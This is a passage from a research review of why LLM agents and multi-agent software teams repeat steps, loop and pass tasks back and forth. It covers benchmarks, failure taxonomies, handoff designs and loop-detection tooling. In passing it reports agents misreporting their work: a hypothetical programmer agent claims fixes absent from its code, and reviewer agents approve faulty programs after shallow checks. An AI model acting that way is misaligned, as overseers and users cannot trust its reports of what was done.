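where $\Delta_{\text{copy}}$ is the change when the transcript contains the call and the acknowledgement, and $\Delta_{\text{meaning}}$ is the further change when the error message replaces the acknowledgement. If the models made good use of error messages, $\Delta_{\text{meaning}}$ would be large and negative. For the smallest model the sum was $23.9 = 21.7 + 2.2$. On average, copying accounted for 83% of the effect. In a second test, where the models repaired short programs, the error messages did push them slightly away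 from the failed code, but copying far outweighed this.

A higher probability doesn't always change what the agent does. If the six models had always chosen their most probable token, they would have repeated the failed call exactly in 19% of cases on average. Nearly all of these cases came from the three SmolLM2 models, whose rates were 43%, 41% and 27%. The rate was 3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and zero for the other two models.

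Gumaan's result seems to contradict Chen and colleagues' finding that a record of a call makes the agent less likely to repeat it. But Chen and colleagues removed the record of a call that the agent had chosen itself and would probably choose again. Gumaan supplied mistakes that the models were unlikely to make unprompted, so there was little repetition for the record to prevent and plenty of text to copy. The two studies also used models of very different sizes, and larger models in Gumaan's test generally copied less. Gumaan's fitted line reaches zero effect at about 38 billion parameters, but Gumaan warns against relying on this estimate because it ranged from 20 to 79 billion when single models were left out.

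When Gumaan let the models run freely, deleting the failed attempt was the worst option. It multiplied exact repeats by 2.6, because it returned the model to the situation that had produced the mistake. Telling the model not to repeat failed calls didn't reduce repetition. Replacing the failed call with a short description of the fault, such as a badly formatted argument, gave the agent something new to read and left no failed call to copy. This removed 76% of the effect.

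### Reasoning models that go in circles

Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, so they have much more of their own text to repeat. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave several open models problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They counted an answer as looping if a 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times. This criterion is far stricter than Chen and colleagues' definition, which requires only a single repeated call.

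At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family looped in 76% of answers, and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family looped in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of answers, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose answers it was trained on, looped in 4%. A model that had learned QwQ-32B's behaviour perfectly would loop no more often than QwQ-32B, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that imperfect learning is a main cause. OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more often on harder problems, with loops on 51% of the hardest and 13% of the easiest.

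They explain how imperfect learning could produce loops with a small calculation. Suppose the training examples take a correct but difficult step with probability $1-p$ and an easy step, such as restating a known fact, with probability $p$. The correct step differs from case to case, and the student can't tell which of $n$ possible steps is right. The best it can do is spread the probability evenly, giving each difficult step $(1-p)/n$, while the easy step keeps all of $p$. The easy step becomes the student's top choice when

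$$\frac{1-p}{n} < p$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, each difficult step has a probability of 0.14 and the easy step has 0.3. A student that always takes its most probable step therefore never makes progress, even though the training examples do so 70% of the time. If the easy step leads back to the same point, the student loops. Pipis and colleagues trained small models on a path-finding puzzle with these values, and the models looped at low temperature.

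In one contest problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B had to pair twelve letters into six alphabetically sorted words. It counted the possible pairings correctly, then kept restating that each word was a sorted pair. In another, it made progress but reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake several times. The researchers attribute this second kind of loop to correlated errors, meaning that a model that makes a mistake at one point tends to repeat it at similar points.

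Raising the temperature removed most loops, but the small models' answers remained much longer than the teacher's. Random choices can get a model out of a loop without teaching it the difficult step.

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a test of 700 tasks that tend to cause loops, including long divisions, logical paradoxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The paper distinguishes numerical loops, which repeat digits, from statement loops, which repeat sentences.

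| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, not a reasoning model | 24.8% | 0.6% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with thinking | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, with thinking | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% |

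Statement loops were rare in models without reasoning training. Larger models looped less in the DeepSeek-R1 family, as in the study by Pipis and colleagues, but Qwen3's total loop rate stayed between 27% and 31% from 8 to 32 billion parameters. The Gemini and Claude models in the table didn't loop on AIME problems or on a general set of graduate-level questions, so their 5% rate applies to tasks that Duan and colleagues chose because they tend to cause loops.

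Statement loops often began when the model could neither solve the problem nor stop. It would write "But" or "Wait" and try again. The researchers grouped sentences by the model's internal activity and found that it was cycling through the same few ideas before it began to repeat exact wording. By then, the model was giving most of its attention to the start of the text and to the most recent tokens, which were now repetitions themselves.

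A detector that read the model's internal activity predicted between 64% and 76% of loops, depending on the model, typically about 40 sentences before the text began to repeat. It also wrongly flagged 24% to 34% of the runs that didn't loop, so stopping every flagged run would cut off many that were fine.

### Placing a model in someone else's loop

Loops are hard to compare across models because each model gets stuck in a different place, if at all. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) therefore froze agents' runs just before a revealing decision and gave every model the same history. In one set of cases, from web and software tasks, the history already contained repeated actions that weren't working. A good agent should notice this and try something else.

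A judge model, OpenAI's o4-mini, rated the tested model's reasoning and next action as faithful to the history, clearly unfaithful, or in between, as when an agent keeps exploring without recognising the problem. With repetitive histories, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a clearly unfaithful response in 22.7% of cases, GPT-4o in 34.5% and Llama-3.1-70B in 59.1%. Size made little difference among the Qwen2.5 models, with rates of 35.1% at 7 billion parameters and 31.2% at 72 billion.

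Small differences between these rates mean little, since the judge agreed with human annotators on only 75.6% of a sample of 160 cases. The method also records only one decision, so it can't show how long a model would have stayed stuck. But it shows that a model may continue a failing pattern it didn't start.

### Results from 2026

The models in MIRAGE-Bench are now old, but newer studies still found frequent repetition in agents, mostly in weaker ones. In *SciAgentGym* (2026), a test of scientific tool use, the small model Qwen3-VL-8B made 16.55 tool calls per task and got 23.4% of answers right, while GPT-5 made 3.41 calls and got 41.3% right. The weaker models often called similar tools again without getting new information. In *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026), about a fifth of two web agents' actions were repeats, even though the program stopped a run when an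 agent repeated an action more than three times on an unchanged page.

An agent that makes good single decisions can still loop on longer tasks. The fast decision model that Yu and colleagues tested picked the right tool in all 200 single-choice cases. But in the longer tasks it failed, 48%, 88% and 77% of its steps on three benchmarks were repeats. A step counted as a repeat only from the third time the model took the same action in the same state.

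Larger commercial models also repeat themselves. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* tested models under anonymous labels, and one of them made an identical tool call at least three times in a row in 12.4% of its samples. Chen and colleagues ran Gemini models with full and shortened histories. Gemini 3.1 Pro looped the least of these models with its full history, but its loop rate rose 2.9-fold with a shortened one. With shortened histories, it failed 48% of the runs in which it looped and 12% of the others. Hard tasks may cause both loops and failures, so the gap doesn't measure how much harm looping does.

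These tests differ too much to show a trend, but they suggest that endless word-for-word repetition has become rare in strong models on ordinary problems. Agents still often redo an earlier step, especially when they have lost part of their history.

Training can reduce this repetition. Chen and colleagues searched an agent's own runs for repeated calls and paired each with the first different, non-looping action that came later. They then trained the model to prefer the later action, without using data on whether the task had succeeded. This cut Qwen3-8B's loop rate from 57.3% to 6.1% and its steps per task from 15.0 to 4.7, but its success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%. For this model, the loops had mostly wasted time on tasks it couldn't solve anyway. Qwen3-32B's success rate rose more, from 37.7% to 44.8%.

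### What changes with a partner

Models tend to repeat repeated text even when they didn't write it. Xu and colleagues pasted in the sentences, Gumaan supplied the failed calls, and the models in MIRAGE-Bench inherited other agents' histories. Repetition by a partner should therefore have a similar effect, and when two agents exchange the same sentence, each round adds two copies to the transcript. Labels that show who wrote each message may weaken the effect, but none of these three experiments tested this. Teams that redo completed steps can also lose their records in the same way as a single agent.

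But a partner can also break the repetition. Pipis and colleagues took OpenThinker3-1.5B's answer to the letter-pairing problem, cut it off just before the final loop, and had QwQ-32B continue it. QwQ-32B made substantial progress, even though it always chose its most probable token. A second copy of OpenThinker3-1.5B, given the same text and instructions, would have gone into the same loop. Copies talking to each other could choose differently only because of differences in their role prompts, private information or random sampling.

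The new material need not come from a more capable model. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), an agent acting in a physical environment fell into fewer action loops when its observations were noisier, and it succeeded more often in conditions with fewer loops. Even an unhelpful change in what the agent reads may be enough to alter its next choice. If so, how long a pair of agents stays stuck would depend on how likely one of them is, at each turn, to write something different enough to break the loop.

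The partner's replies can also make an agent more likely to repeat itself. Suppose a programmer agent's call fails because a date is in the wrong format. If the tester agent quotes the whole call in its reply, the transcript then contains a second copy of the mistake. Saying only that the date was in the wrong format would identify the problem and give the programmer less to copy.

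## Repeated steps in software-team frameworks

ChatDev and MetaGPT, two open-source frameworks from 2023, organise agents like the staff of a software company. A person describes a program in a sentence or two, and the agents plan, write and check it. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two frameworks divide the work.

ChatDev's agents play roles including chief executive, chief technology officer, programmer, reviewer and tester. They work in three phases: design, coding and testing. Testing consists of a code review, which examines the program without running it, and a system test, which runs it. In each such subtask, two agents talk to each other. One opens with the goal and the other helps to reach it, much as CAMEL's user and assistant did. The subtask ends when either agent writes an agreed phrase.

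MetaGPT works more like an assembly line. Its role prompts contain standard operating procedures, the routines that people in those jobs would follow, and each specialist passes the product to the next, for example from a coder to a verifier. In principle, a stage ends when the product is passed on, so two agents don't have to agree that they have finished.

Like CAMEL's end token, ChatDev's phrase depends on the agents' judgement, so a conversation can end too early or go on too long. The chief product officer, another ChatDev role, sometimes ended a conversation without the chief executive's agreement. In other conversations, neither agent may be satisfied enough to write the phrase. A designer can guard against this by ending the phase when the programmer returns unchanged code or after a maximum number of rounds, since neither rule depends on the agents' judgement.

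### A review that never closes

Cemri and colleagues asked ChatDev for a version of Wordle, a game in which players guess a new five-letter word each day. The program it wrote chose from a fixed list of words. When they explicitly ruled out a fixed word bank and asked for a random new word every day, ChatDev still wrote a program with a fixed list, and this one had some new errors.

A fault like this could also make a reviewer and a programmer repeat the same exchange within a single run. In an invented example, the programmer's first version uses the date to pick a word from a list of 50. The reviewer writes, "The words are hard-coded. Please remove the fixed list." The programmer moves the words to a separate file and replies that the program no longer contains a list. The reviewer opens the file and repeats the request. The programmer then shuffles the words at the start of each game and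 says the choice is now random. The reviewer objects a third time, and the programmer puts the list back into the program under a new name.

Both agents are still in their roles, and the reviewer is right every time. But an agreement rule can't end this exchange unless the reviewer drops its objection or the programmer declares the work finished. A rule that stops the exchange when the code is unchanged fails too, because the program's text changes every round. Only the limit on rounds is certain to end the exchange, and the program then goes on to the next phase with the same 50 words.

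A test would let the framework detect that the programmer had changed the text without fixing the fault. If the framework ran the game for 60 consecutive dates, it would get at most 50 different words rather than the required 60, however the programmer had arranged the list. The reviewer could then quote this result instead of repeating the request.

The reviewers that Cemri and colleagues observed were often much less persistent than the one in this example. Many checked only whether the code compiled or still contained comments marking unfinished work, even when their prompts asked for a thorough check. One chess program passed ChatDev's reviews without ever being checked against the rules of chess, and it failed when it ran. A reviewer like that might have accepted the first version of the word game, which would have prevented the loop. Stricter reviewers could therefore cause more loops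 if the programmer can't do what they ask.

More recent data also show coding agents failing to complete repairs. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, labelled the errors in 3,211 failed group discussions, some of them between agents with roles such as writer and reviewer. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, 37.1% of failed runs contained an attempted repair that was still wrong, compared with 11.9% on other tasks. The agents could not see the tests used to grade their code, so they could not check repairs against them.

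### What went wrong in 1,642 runs

Cemri and colleagues collected records of 1,642 runs from seven frameworks. ChatDev and MetaGPT account for 760 of them, and another 597 come from AG2 agents answering mostly mathematical questions. The rest come from Magentic-One, from a team of agents that operates simulated everyday apps, and from HyperAgent and OpenManus, which worked on programming tasks. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%, but the frameworks were not all tested on the same tasks.

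Six experts read 150 records, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, and noted whatever went wrong, without a preset list of failures, until they found nothing new. Three annotators then labelled the same records independently, five at a time, and revised the definitions wherever they disagreed. After three rounds they had 14 types of failure.

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that annotators will sometimes agree by chance:

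$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of judgements on which two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. The human annotators reached a kappa of 0.88. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the full collection. It agreed with experts on 94% of judgements in a sample that both had labelled, for a kappa of 0.77.

These two figures imply that $p_e$ was about 0.74. Most types of failure are absent from most runs, so even two annotators who ignored the records could agree about three times out of four. The experts confirmed 83% of the failures that o1 reported, and o1 missed 23% of those they had found. Its labels are accurate enough for broad comparisons but not for detecting small differences.

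The 14 types fall into three categories. System design issues include unclear instructions and lost history. Inter-agent misalignment includes ignoring a partner's input or withholding information. Task verification covers stopping too early or checking badly.

| Category | Share of failures | Most common type |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues | 44.2% | Step repetition, 15.7% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 32.3% | Action that doesn't match the agent's reasoning, 13.2% |
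| Task verification | 23.5% | Incorrect verification, 9.1% |

Step repetition, in which agents needlessly redo completed steps, was the most common of the 14 types. Failure to recognise termination conditions, which can keep agents working after they should have stopped, came third at 12.4%. These figures come from the paper's third version (October 2025) and differ from those in earlier versions.

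The 14 shares add up to 100%, so the 15.7% for repeated steps is a share of all the failures found, not of runs. The proportion of runs with a repeated step depends on how many types of failure an average run contained. It would be about 31% if the average were two, and about 63% if it were four.

The shares also depend on which frameworks the researchers included. OpenManus and HyperAgent repeated steps especially often but contributed only 30 runs each. A collection with more runs from these two and fewer mathematical questions would probably have given a higher figure for repeated steps.

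A single stuck exchange can also receive several labels. In the invented review of the word game, the programmer repeated a step, disregarded the reviewer's input and described changes that were missing from the code, and the pair did not recognise when to stop. Cemri and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.63 between individual types of failure, and they warn that an automated annotator may confuse types with similar symptoms. The label "step repetition" therefore describes what happened in a run, but not why the agents kept going.

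### Better organisation or better models?

Cemri and colleagues concentrated on failures they thought better design could reduce. They tested two changes to ChatDev, keeping GPT-4o as the model. The first clarified the agents' roles and gave the chief executive agent the final say, which raised the success rate by 9.4%. The second added a check of the program against the task's overall goal, which raised the success rate by 15.6%. If these are percentage points, the larger gain is about five extra working programs on a set of 30 tasks. Neither change specifically targeted repetition.

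A comparison between frameworks also suggests that design matters. When both used GPT-4o on the same programming tasks, MetaGPT had 60–68% fewer failures than ChatDev in the first two categories, but 1.56 times as many verification failures.

The researchers argue that better models alone will not be enough, because even an organisation of very capable people can fail catastrophically if its structure is flawed. They present this as a conjecture, and their experiments support only part of it. The gains in ChatDev show that a better structure can help a given model, but not how a much better model would have performed in the old structure. When the researchers ran MetaGPT with two models, GPT-4o had 39% fewer system design failures than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so failures they class as design issues can also depend heavily on the model. Success rates stayed low even after the changes to ChatDev,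 which could be due to remaining flaws in its structure or to the limits of GPT-4o.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) compared different models and structures on the same tasks. The agents worked alone and had to find the causes of 35 incidents in cloud software. In an ordinary cycle of reasoning and tool calls, GPT-5.1 found the cause in at least two of three attempts for 11.4% of incidents, and Gemini 3 Flash did so for 74.3%.

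The researchers then had a conventional program manage the investigation. It chose which component the model should examine next, allowed at most five examinations of each component, and marked a component as undecided if the model kept changing its diagnosis. GPT-5.1 rose to 88.6% and Gemini 3 Flash to 94.3%. When the researchers instead described the same procedure in the prompt and left the model to carry it out, GPT-5.1 scored 2.9% and Gemini 3 Flash 0%.

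This is stronger evidence that structure matters than the changes to ChatDev were. But replacing GPT-5.1 with Gemini 3 Flash in the same structure also gained 63 points. A better model made up for much of what the structure lacked when an agent worked alone, and it may also prevent some of the repetition in software teams.

### Repeated steps in successful runs

Jha and colleagues also used the 14 failure types to compare successful and failed runs of their ordinary agents. Step repetition was the most common type for all three models, but it did little to distinguish successful runs from failed ones. For Gemini 3 Flash, it occurred in 71% of one group and 59% of the other. From the paper's wording, 71% appears to be the rate for successful runs, although a neighbouring comparison lists failed runs first. Incorrect verification differed much more, occurring in 66% of failed runs and 14% of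 successful ones.

The table illustrates the difference using 100 successful and 100 failed runs. It shows how many runs with and without each label would have failed, under both readings of the repetition figures.

| Label | Failures among runs with the label | Failures among runs without it |
|---|---|---|
| Step repetition, if 71% is for successful runs | 59 of 130 (45%) | 41 of 70 (59%) |
| Step repetition, if 71% is for failed runs | 71 of 130 (55%) | 29 of 70 (41%) |
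| Incorrect verification | 66 of 80 (83%) | 34 of 120 (28%) |

On the first reading, runs with repeated steps failed less often, but the sample may be too small to support either reading. Jha and colleagues counted 36 instances of step repetition for Gemini 3 Flash. If each instance was a separate run, the two percentages imply a total of only 51 to 61 runs, too few to distinguish 71% from 59% reliably.

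They suggest that some repetition may be a natural part of exploration. For example, an agent might fetch the same data again because a new hypothesis gives it a reason to look at them differently. But when they examined repeated tool calls, they found no evidence of this kind of productive repetition. In most repeats, the agent reran a failed call without correcting it. About 12% of the calls made by GPT-OSS-120B, the most repetitive model, were repeats. These findings suggest that much of the repetition was wasteful but that the agents often recovered from it.

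### What would show that repetition causes failure

Repeated steps can be common in failed runs without causing the failures. As with single agents, hard tasks may cause both repetition and failure. A failing run may also continue until it reaches its limit, which leaves more time to repeat steps. Pitre and colleagues found that discussions ending after one round were correct 82.1% of the time, against 46.4% for longer ones. They think early agreement often means the question was easy. Stopping every discussion after one round would not raise accuracy to 82.1%.

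Finding no difference in the totals also doesn't show that repetition has no effect. Rerunning the tests after an edit may help one run succeed, while repeating a broken command may use up another run's budget. If both count as step repetition, their effects could cancel out.

Pitre and colleagues labelled 500 successful discussions for comparison and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Agents persisted with a wrong framing of the question after a correction in 8% of successful discussions and 60% of failed ones. This label partly restates the result, because a group that sticks to a wrong framing will usually give a wrong answer. The difference is therefore limited evidence that the error causes failure. The same applies to incorrect verification, which means approving faulty work.

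The researchers also used different procedures to label successful and failed discussions. The model annotating successful discussions was not given the outcome, whereas the procedure for failed ones assumed that something had gone wrong. The researchers therefore interpret only large differences between the two groups. They have no label for step repetition. The closest is oscillating consensus, in which a group keeps switching or splitting between answers. It appeared in 14.4% of successful discussions and 28.7% of failed ones.

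To isolate causes, Pitre and colleagues compared set-ups that differed in only one respect, using the same questions for both. Letting agents retrieve evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of multi-step reasoning questions. Going from three to seven agents did not significantly reduce failures, and assigning explicit roles had no detectable effect.

Adding a supervisor reduced oscillation but not the overall failure rate. This is the closest the study comes to testing whether oscillation makes a group fail, and it suggests that stopping the oscillation may not be enough. But a supervisor can also choose the wrong answer or ask unhelpful questions, which could have cancelled out any benefit from reduced oscillation. The result also may not apply to software teams, because the researchers used the coding tasks only to compare failure rates, not to measure errors such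 as oscillation, and they say that their data don't fully capture software-development agents.

A more direct test could start from saved ChatDev reviews, each stopped just after the reviewer had repeated a request. The experimenter would make several copies of each review and assign them at random to three groups. In the first, the agents would continue as usual. In the second, the framework would end the review and pass the current code to the next phase. In the third, it would replace the repeated request with the output of a failing test. The experimenter would then score the finished programs with hidden tests.

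If the first two groups did equally well, the extra rounds neither helped nor harmed the program. If the third group did better than both, the programmer had probably needed more specific information. Chen and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to expect the first result, since training removed most of a small agent's repeated calls and barely changed its success rate. But that agent worked alone, with no reviewer whose repeated objection might have been correct.

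## Tasks passed back and forth, and agents that undo each other's work

ChatDev's code sets in advance which agents talk in each phase. Other frameworks let the agents choose, so that each can pass a request to another agent better suited to it. Developers call this transfer of control a handoff.

Suppose an online shop has three agents. Billing handles payments, Accounts handles subscriptions and Support handles faults in the app, and each is instructed to pass on anything outside its role. A customer writes, "The app crashed while I was paying, and now I have two subscriptions. Please sort this out." Billing passes the request to Accounts because the customer has an extra subscription. Accounts passes it to Support because a crash created the duplicate. By now the app is working again and the customer mainly wants a refund, so Support passes the request back to Billing.

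None of the agents has broken its instructions. Billing could have refunded the second payment, and Accounts could have cancelled the second subscription, but the instructions don't specify which agent must resolve the request, so the agents can pass it around again.

If there are $n$ agents and nobody keeps a task, it must return to an agent that has already had it within $n$ handoffs, because by then it has had $n+1$ holders. One return doesn't make a loop, since Billing now reads a longer transcript and may decide differently. Suppose, to keep things simple, that every agent passes the task on with the same probability $q$, whatever has happened before. The expected number of handoffs is then

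$$\frac{q}{1-q}$$

With $q = 0.9$, this gives an average of 9 handoffs, and 7% of tasks change hands at least 25 times. With $q = 0.99$, the average is 99 handoffs, and 78% of tasks change hands at least 25 times. In a real system, $q$ would change during the exchange. It might rise as the transcript fills up with handoffs for the model to copy, or fall if an agent detects that it has received the request before.

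### Handoff loops that developers have reported

In *The Perils of Infinite Loops in a Multi-Agent System*, a user of LlamaIndex, a framework for building agents, describes a system with one agent for addition and another for multiplication. When the user typed "Multiply the last answer by 2", the system transferred the request endlessly. If the last answer came from the addition agent, the multiplication agent may not have had that number, and the addition agent had no tool for multiplying it. Another forum member suggested logging the chat history at every model call, which would show whether the number was passed along with the request.

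A developer on Google's cloud forum described, in *Vertex AI Agent Builder*, a system with a steering agent and four sub-agents. The developer wrote one rule that let sub-agent A pass the user to B and another that let B pass the user to A, and together they caused looping. CrewAI, a framework for teams of role-playing agents, has a setting that lets agents delegate work to each other. Hou and colleagues cite a 2024 report from its issue tracker titled "allow_delegation=True leading to infinite loop". According to *L3*, a post on the forum of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, CrewAI later turned this setting off by default.

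People write such posts when something has gone wrong, so the posts can't show how often handoffs loop. They also seldom establish the cause. In *How to limit token usage*, Raja_Speet reported that a CrewAI agent sometimes called tools in an endless loop despite a limit of five iterations. A helper suspected that the agent was using up its iterations and then delegating to another agent, which failed in turn. Raja_Speet replied that no agent had delegated anything. The agent would write that it had to stop reusing the same input, and then call the tool again with that input. The limit may not have been active, because Raja_Speet had written its name as "max_iters" instead of "max_iter". Raja_Speet later conceded that this was a typo, but didn't make clear whether it was also in the code.

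### Restricting who may hand over to whom

Chatwoot, which makes customer-service software, lists endless handoffs as a known problem in its agent framework's documentation. It blames conflicting instructions, overlapping roles and vague rules about when to hand over. It advises giving every agent a distinct responsibility and letting specialists hand a request back only to a central triage agent, an arrangement known as hub and spoke.

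Distinct responsibilities would not have helped the shop, because the customer's request falls under all three of its roles even though they don't overlap. A central agent, or hub, helps more. With $n$ specialists, direct handoffs need $n(n-1)$ routes, whereas a hub needs only $2n$. For the four sub-agents on Google's forum, that means 8 routes instead of 12, and for ten specialists, 20 instead of 90. Every cycle also passes through the hub, where a developer can look for it.

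The hub can still send the request to Billing, get it back and send it to Billing again. In *Supervisor handoff*, a thread on LangChain's forum, a developer asked how to stop a supervisor from repeatedly handing work to the same agent. Better prompts had not helped, so the developer planned to count how often the supervisor called each agent. Someone else with the same problem had some success with a much longer prompt, but thought the results were too random to call it a fix.

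A program can also block circular handoffs. *swink-agent 0.8.0*, a small library for the Rust programming language, keeps a list of the agents that have held the current request. A transfer fails with an error if the receiving agent is already on the list or if the list has reached its maximum length. In the shop, Billing could pass the request to Accounts and Accounts to Support, but Support could not return it to Billing.

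This rule also blocks useful returns. Billing might ask Support to confirm that the app crashed, then need the request back to make the refund. The library starts a new list for each user message, so if Support can only tell the customer to write again, the next message may set off the same two handoffs and end up back with Support.

A better rule for the shop would keep the first agent to receive a request responsible for it. Billing could still ask Accounts and Support for information, but it would have to make the refund or tell the customer why not. *AGENTOPS01-BP02 Design multi-agent handoff procedures with human-in-the-loop escalation*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, similarly calls for clear accountability at every handoff and a way to involve a human reviewer when an agent reaches the limits of its ability. AWS also recommends that agents pass on the full context of a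 task, because otherwise the recipient redoes finished work. In the multiplication example, this would supply the missing number.

### Searching code for cycles without a limit

Handoffs are one of several ways a program can end up calling models forever. Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan (IAL stands for "infinite agentic loop"), which looks for all of them without running the program.

IAL-Scan first reads a project's Python files and lists the parts that matter for repetition: loops, model calls, tool calls, additions to the message history, limits and exits. An ordinary code checker would miss many of the connections between these parts, because the framework makes them when the program runs. For example, a developer may write only that Billing can hand over to Accounts, and the framework then makes the call. The researchers therefore built the behavior of eight frameworks into IAL-Scan.

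The tool then builds a graph whose nodes are mostly calls, loops and changes to the history. An arrow from one node to another means that the first can lead to the second. IAL-Scan searches this graph for strongly connected components, which are groups of nodes where following the arrows can take you from any node to any other. The shop's three agents would form such a group.

Most cycles in agent programs are harmless, so IAL-Scan reports one only if it meets three conditions. The cycle must involve an agent's own activity, unlike a loop that reads a file line by line. Each round must consume resources or add to the stored history, and the cycle as a whole must have no effective limit. An exit that depends on the model's output does not count as a limit, because the model may never produce that output. The language model GPT-5.5 then reads the relevant code for each remaining case and removes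 those it classifies as harmless.

The graph search covered 6,549 agent projects and produced 340 candidates in 264 of them. GPT-5.5 cut these to 74 reports, and two of the researchers confirmed 68 of them by reading the code. In the other six, there was a limit that was hard to find, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

| Pattern | Faults | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retrying after an error | 17 | 10 |
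| Repeated tool calls | 16 | 11 |
| Group conversation with no turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Cycle in a workflow | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that restart the agent | 7 | 2 |
| Nested runs, delegation or evaluator feedback | 5 | 4 |

Delegation appears only in the smallest group. The two largest patterns don't need a second agent. In one of them, an assistant published by NVIDIA checks whether the model's reply is empty. If it is, the program adds "Respond with a real output" to the history and calls the model again, repeating this until the reply isn't empty.

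The 47 affected projects are 0.7% of those searched, and the true share is probably higher. Hou and colleagues looked for faults that IAL-Scan had missed by running a coding agent and a plain language model over the same code and checking their additional alerts. They found seven more faults, but they searched only the 264 projects where the graph search had already found something, not the other 6,285. The filter is also unstable. In three runs on the same 340 candidates, GPT-5.5 kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed faults.

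However, a fault of this kind may never cause trouble. The researchers established that the code allows endless repetition, and NVIDIA's assistant will repeat itself only if the model keeps returning empty replies. For handoffs, missing a harmful loop matters more than reporting a harmless one. If the shop's developer had set a limit of 50 turns, IAL-Scan would have detected both the cycle and the limit and reported nothing, even if the agents passed every difficult request around until turn 50. Whether the agents follow the cycle depends on instructions written in English, and the tool does not predict how a model will respond to them.

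### What the limits count

The most common remedy is a numeric limit, but frameworks count different things. AutoGen's termination conditions apply to the team. According to Microsoft, the team checks them once after each agent's response, even if the agent produced several inner messages before responding. An agent stuck in its own tool calls may therefore never reach the check.

Developers can also combine conditions. An example in Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_agentchat.teams._termination* stops a conversation after ten turns or when somebody writes "TERMINATE". The "or" matters because with "and" the run could continue past turn ten until an agent wrote the word, which would bring back the weakness of CAMEL's end token. Another of AutoGen's conditions ends the run when an agent requests a handoff to a chosen target. The shop could name a human employee as the target so that the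 agents have a way to give up.

LangGraph, a framework by the company LangChain, represents a system as a graph whose nodes do the work. Nodes that run at the same time make up one super-step. According to LangChain, the JavaScript version has a default limit of 25 super-steps, after which the run ends with an error. The limit counts super-steps rather than model calls, so a run can make far more than 25 calls. If a coordinator alternates with ten agents that run in parallel, and each calls the model once per turn, 25 super-steps contain 133 calls, 13 by the coordinator and 120 by the other agents. The difference puzzles developers. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent*, nirgi asked whether the limit referred to super-steps, visits to nodes or model calls.

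LangGraph accounted for 23 of the 68 faults that Hou and colleagues confirmed, more than any other framework, even though it has a built-in limit on super-steps. One likely reason is that developers write loops inside a single node. A node that calls a model repeatedly, as NVIDIA's assistant does, stays within one super-step until it returns, so the counter doesn't increase.

Hou and colleagues describe how the OpenAI Agents SDK limits the number of turns in a run and raises an error when an agent exceeds the limit. This may not stop a loop in which one agent repeatedly calls another as a tool. Suppose an evaluator asks a writer for a report and rejects it until it is good enough, and the only limit is ten turns for each of the writer's attempts. After 50 rejections, the writer may have taken 500 turns without exceeding its limit.

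The same thing happens when agents hand work over. If an agent can make at most $k$ model calls each time it receives a task, and the task changes hands $h$ times, the total number of calls $C$ satisfies

$$C \le k\,(h+1)$$

With a limit of five calls per visit and 100 handoffs, the total can reach 505. Without a limit on $h$, the total has no limit either. In the shop, the agents don't come close to their own limits, because each needs only one call to pass the request on. A limit on each agent works only if the counter carries over between visits instead of restarting whenever the request comes back. Each of the three could then act five times, and the run would end after 15 calls.

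### Stopping a loop without removing its cause

LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* illustrates the recursion-limit error with a graph in which node a leads to node b and b leads back to a. LangChain advises developers who get the error to look for such a cycle or, if their graph is simply large, to raise the limit, which the example sets to 1,000. In the two-node graph, a higher limit only delays the error. If both nodes call a model that rereads the whole transcript, each extra message also costs more than the last.

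An older guide, LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit*, shows how to avoid the error. In its toy program, one node always writes "keep going!" and another always writes "what a great result!". The program can end only if the first node writes "end", which it never does. The guide then adds a counter of remaining steps and ends the program when two are left, so the run finishes normally and returns its latest contents.

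This helps if the partial work has value, but it also hides the fact that something went wrong. A program that receives the output can't distinguish a finished run from an interrupted one unless it checks for an interruption. In the shop, whichever agent held the request last might send the customer a polite closing message even though the customer still has two subscriptions.

Magentic-One's lead agent judges repetition and progress at every step, so the system takes into account the content of a run as well as its length. In the shop, such an agent could notice after a few handoffs that the customer was no closer to a refund and make a new plan. A plan that gave the case to Billing for good would remove the cause of the loop, but one that sent the request to "the responsible specialist" would restart it. A lead agent can also misjudge progress, so a system like this still needs a fixed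 limit as a backup.

### Busy agents that get nothing done

The shop's agents waste time but don't change the customer's account. Agents with permission to make changes can also undo each other's work. In computer science, a livelock is a state in which every process keeps acting but the system as a whole makes no progress, as when two people meet in a narrow corridor and keep stepping to the same side. In a deadlock, every process is waiting for another. AWS recommends detecting deadlocks and timeouts automatically, but a monitor that looks for inactive agents would miss a livelock, because the agents are all still active.

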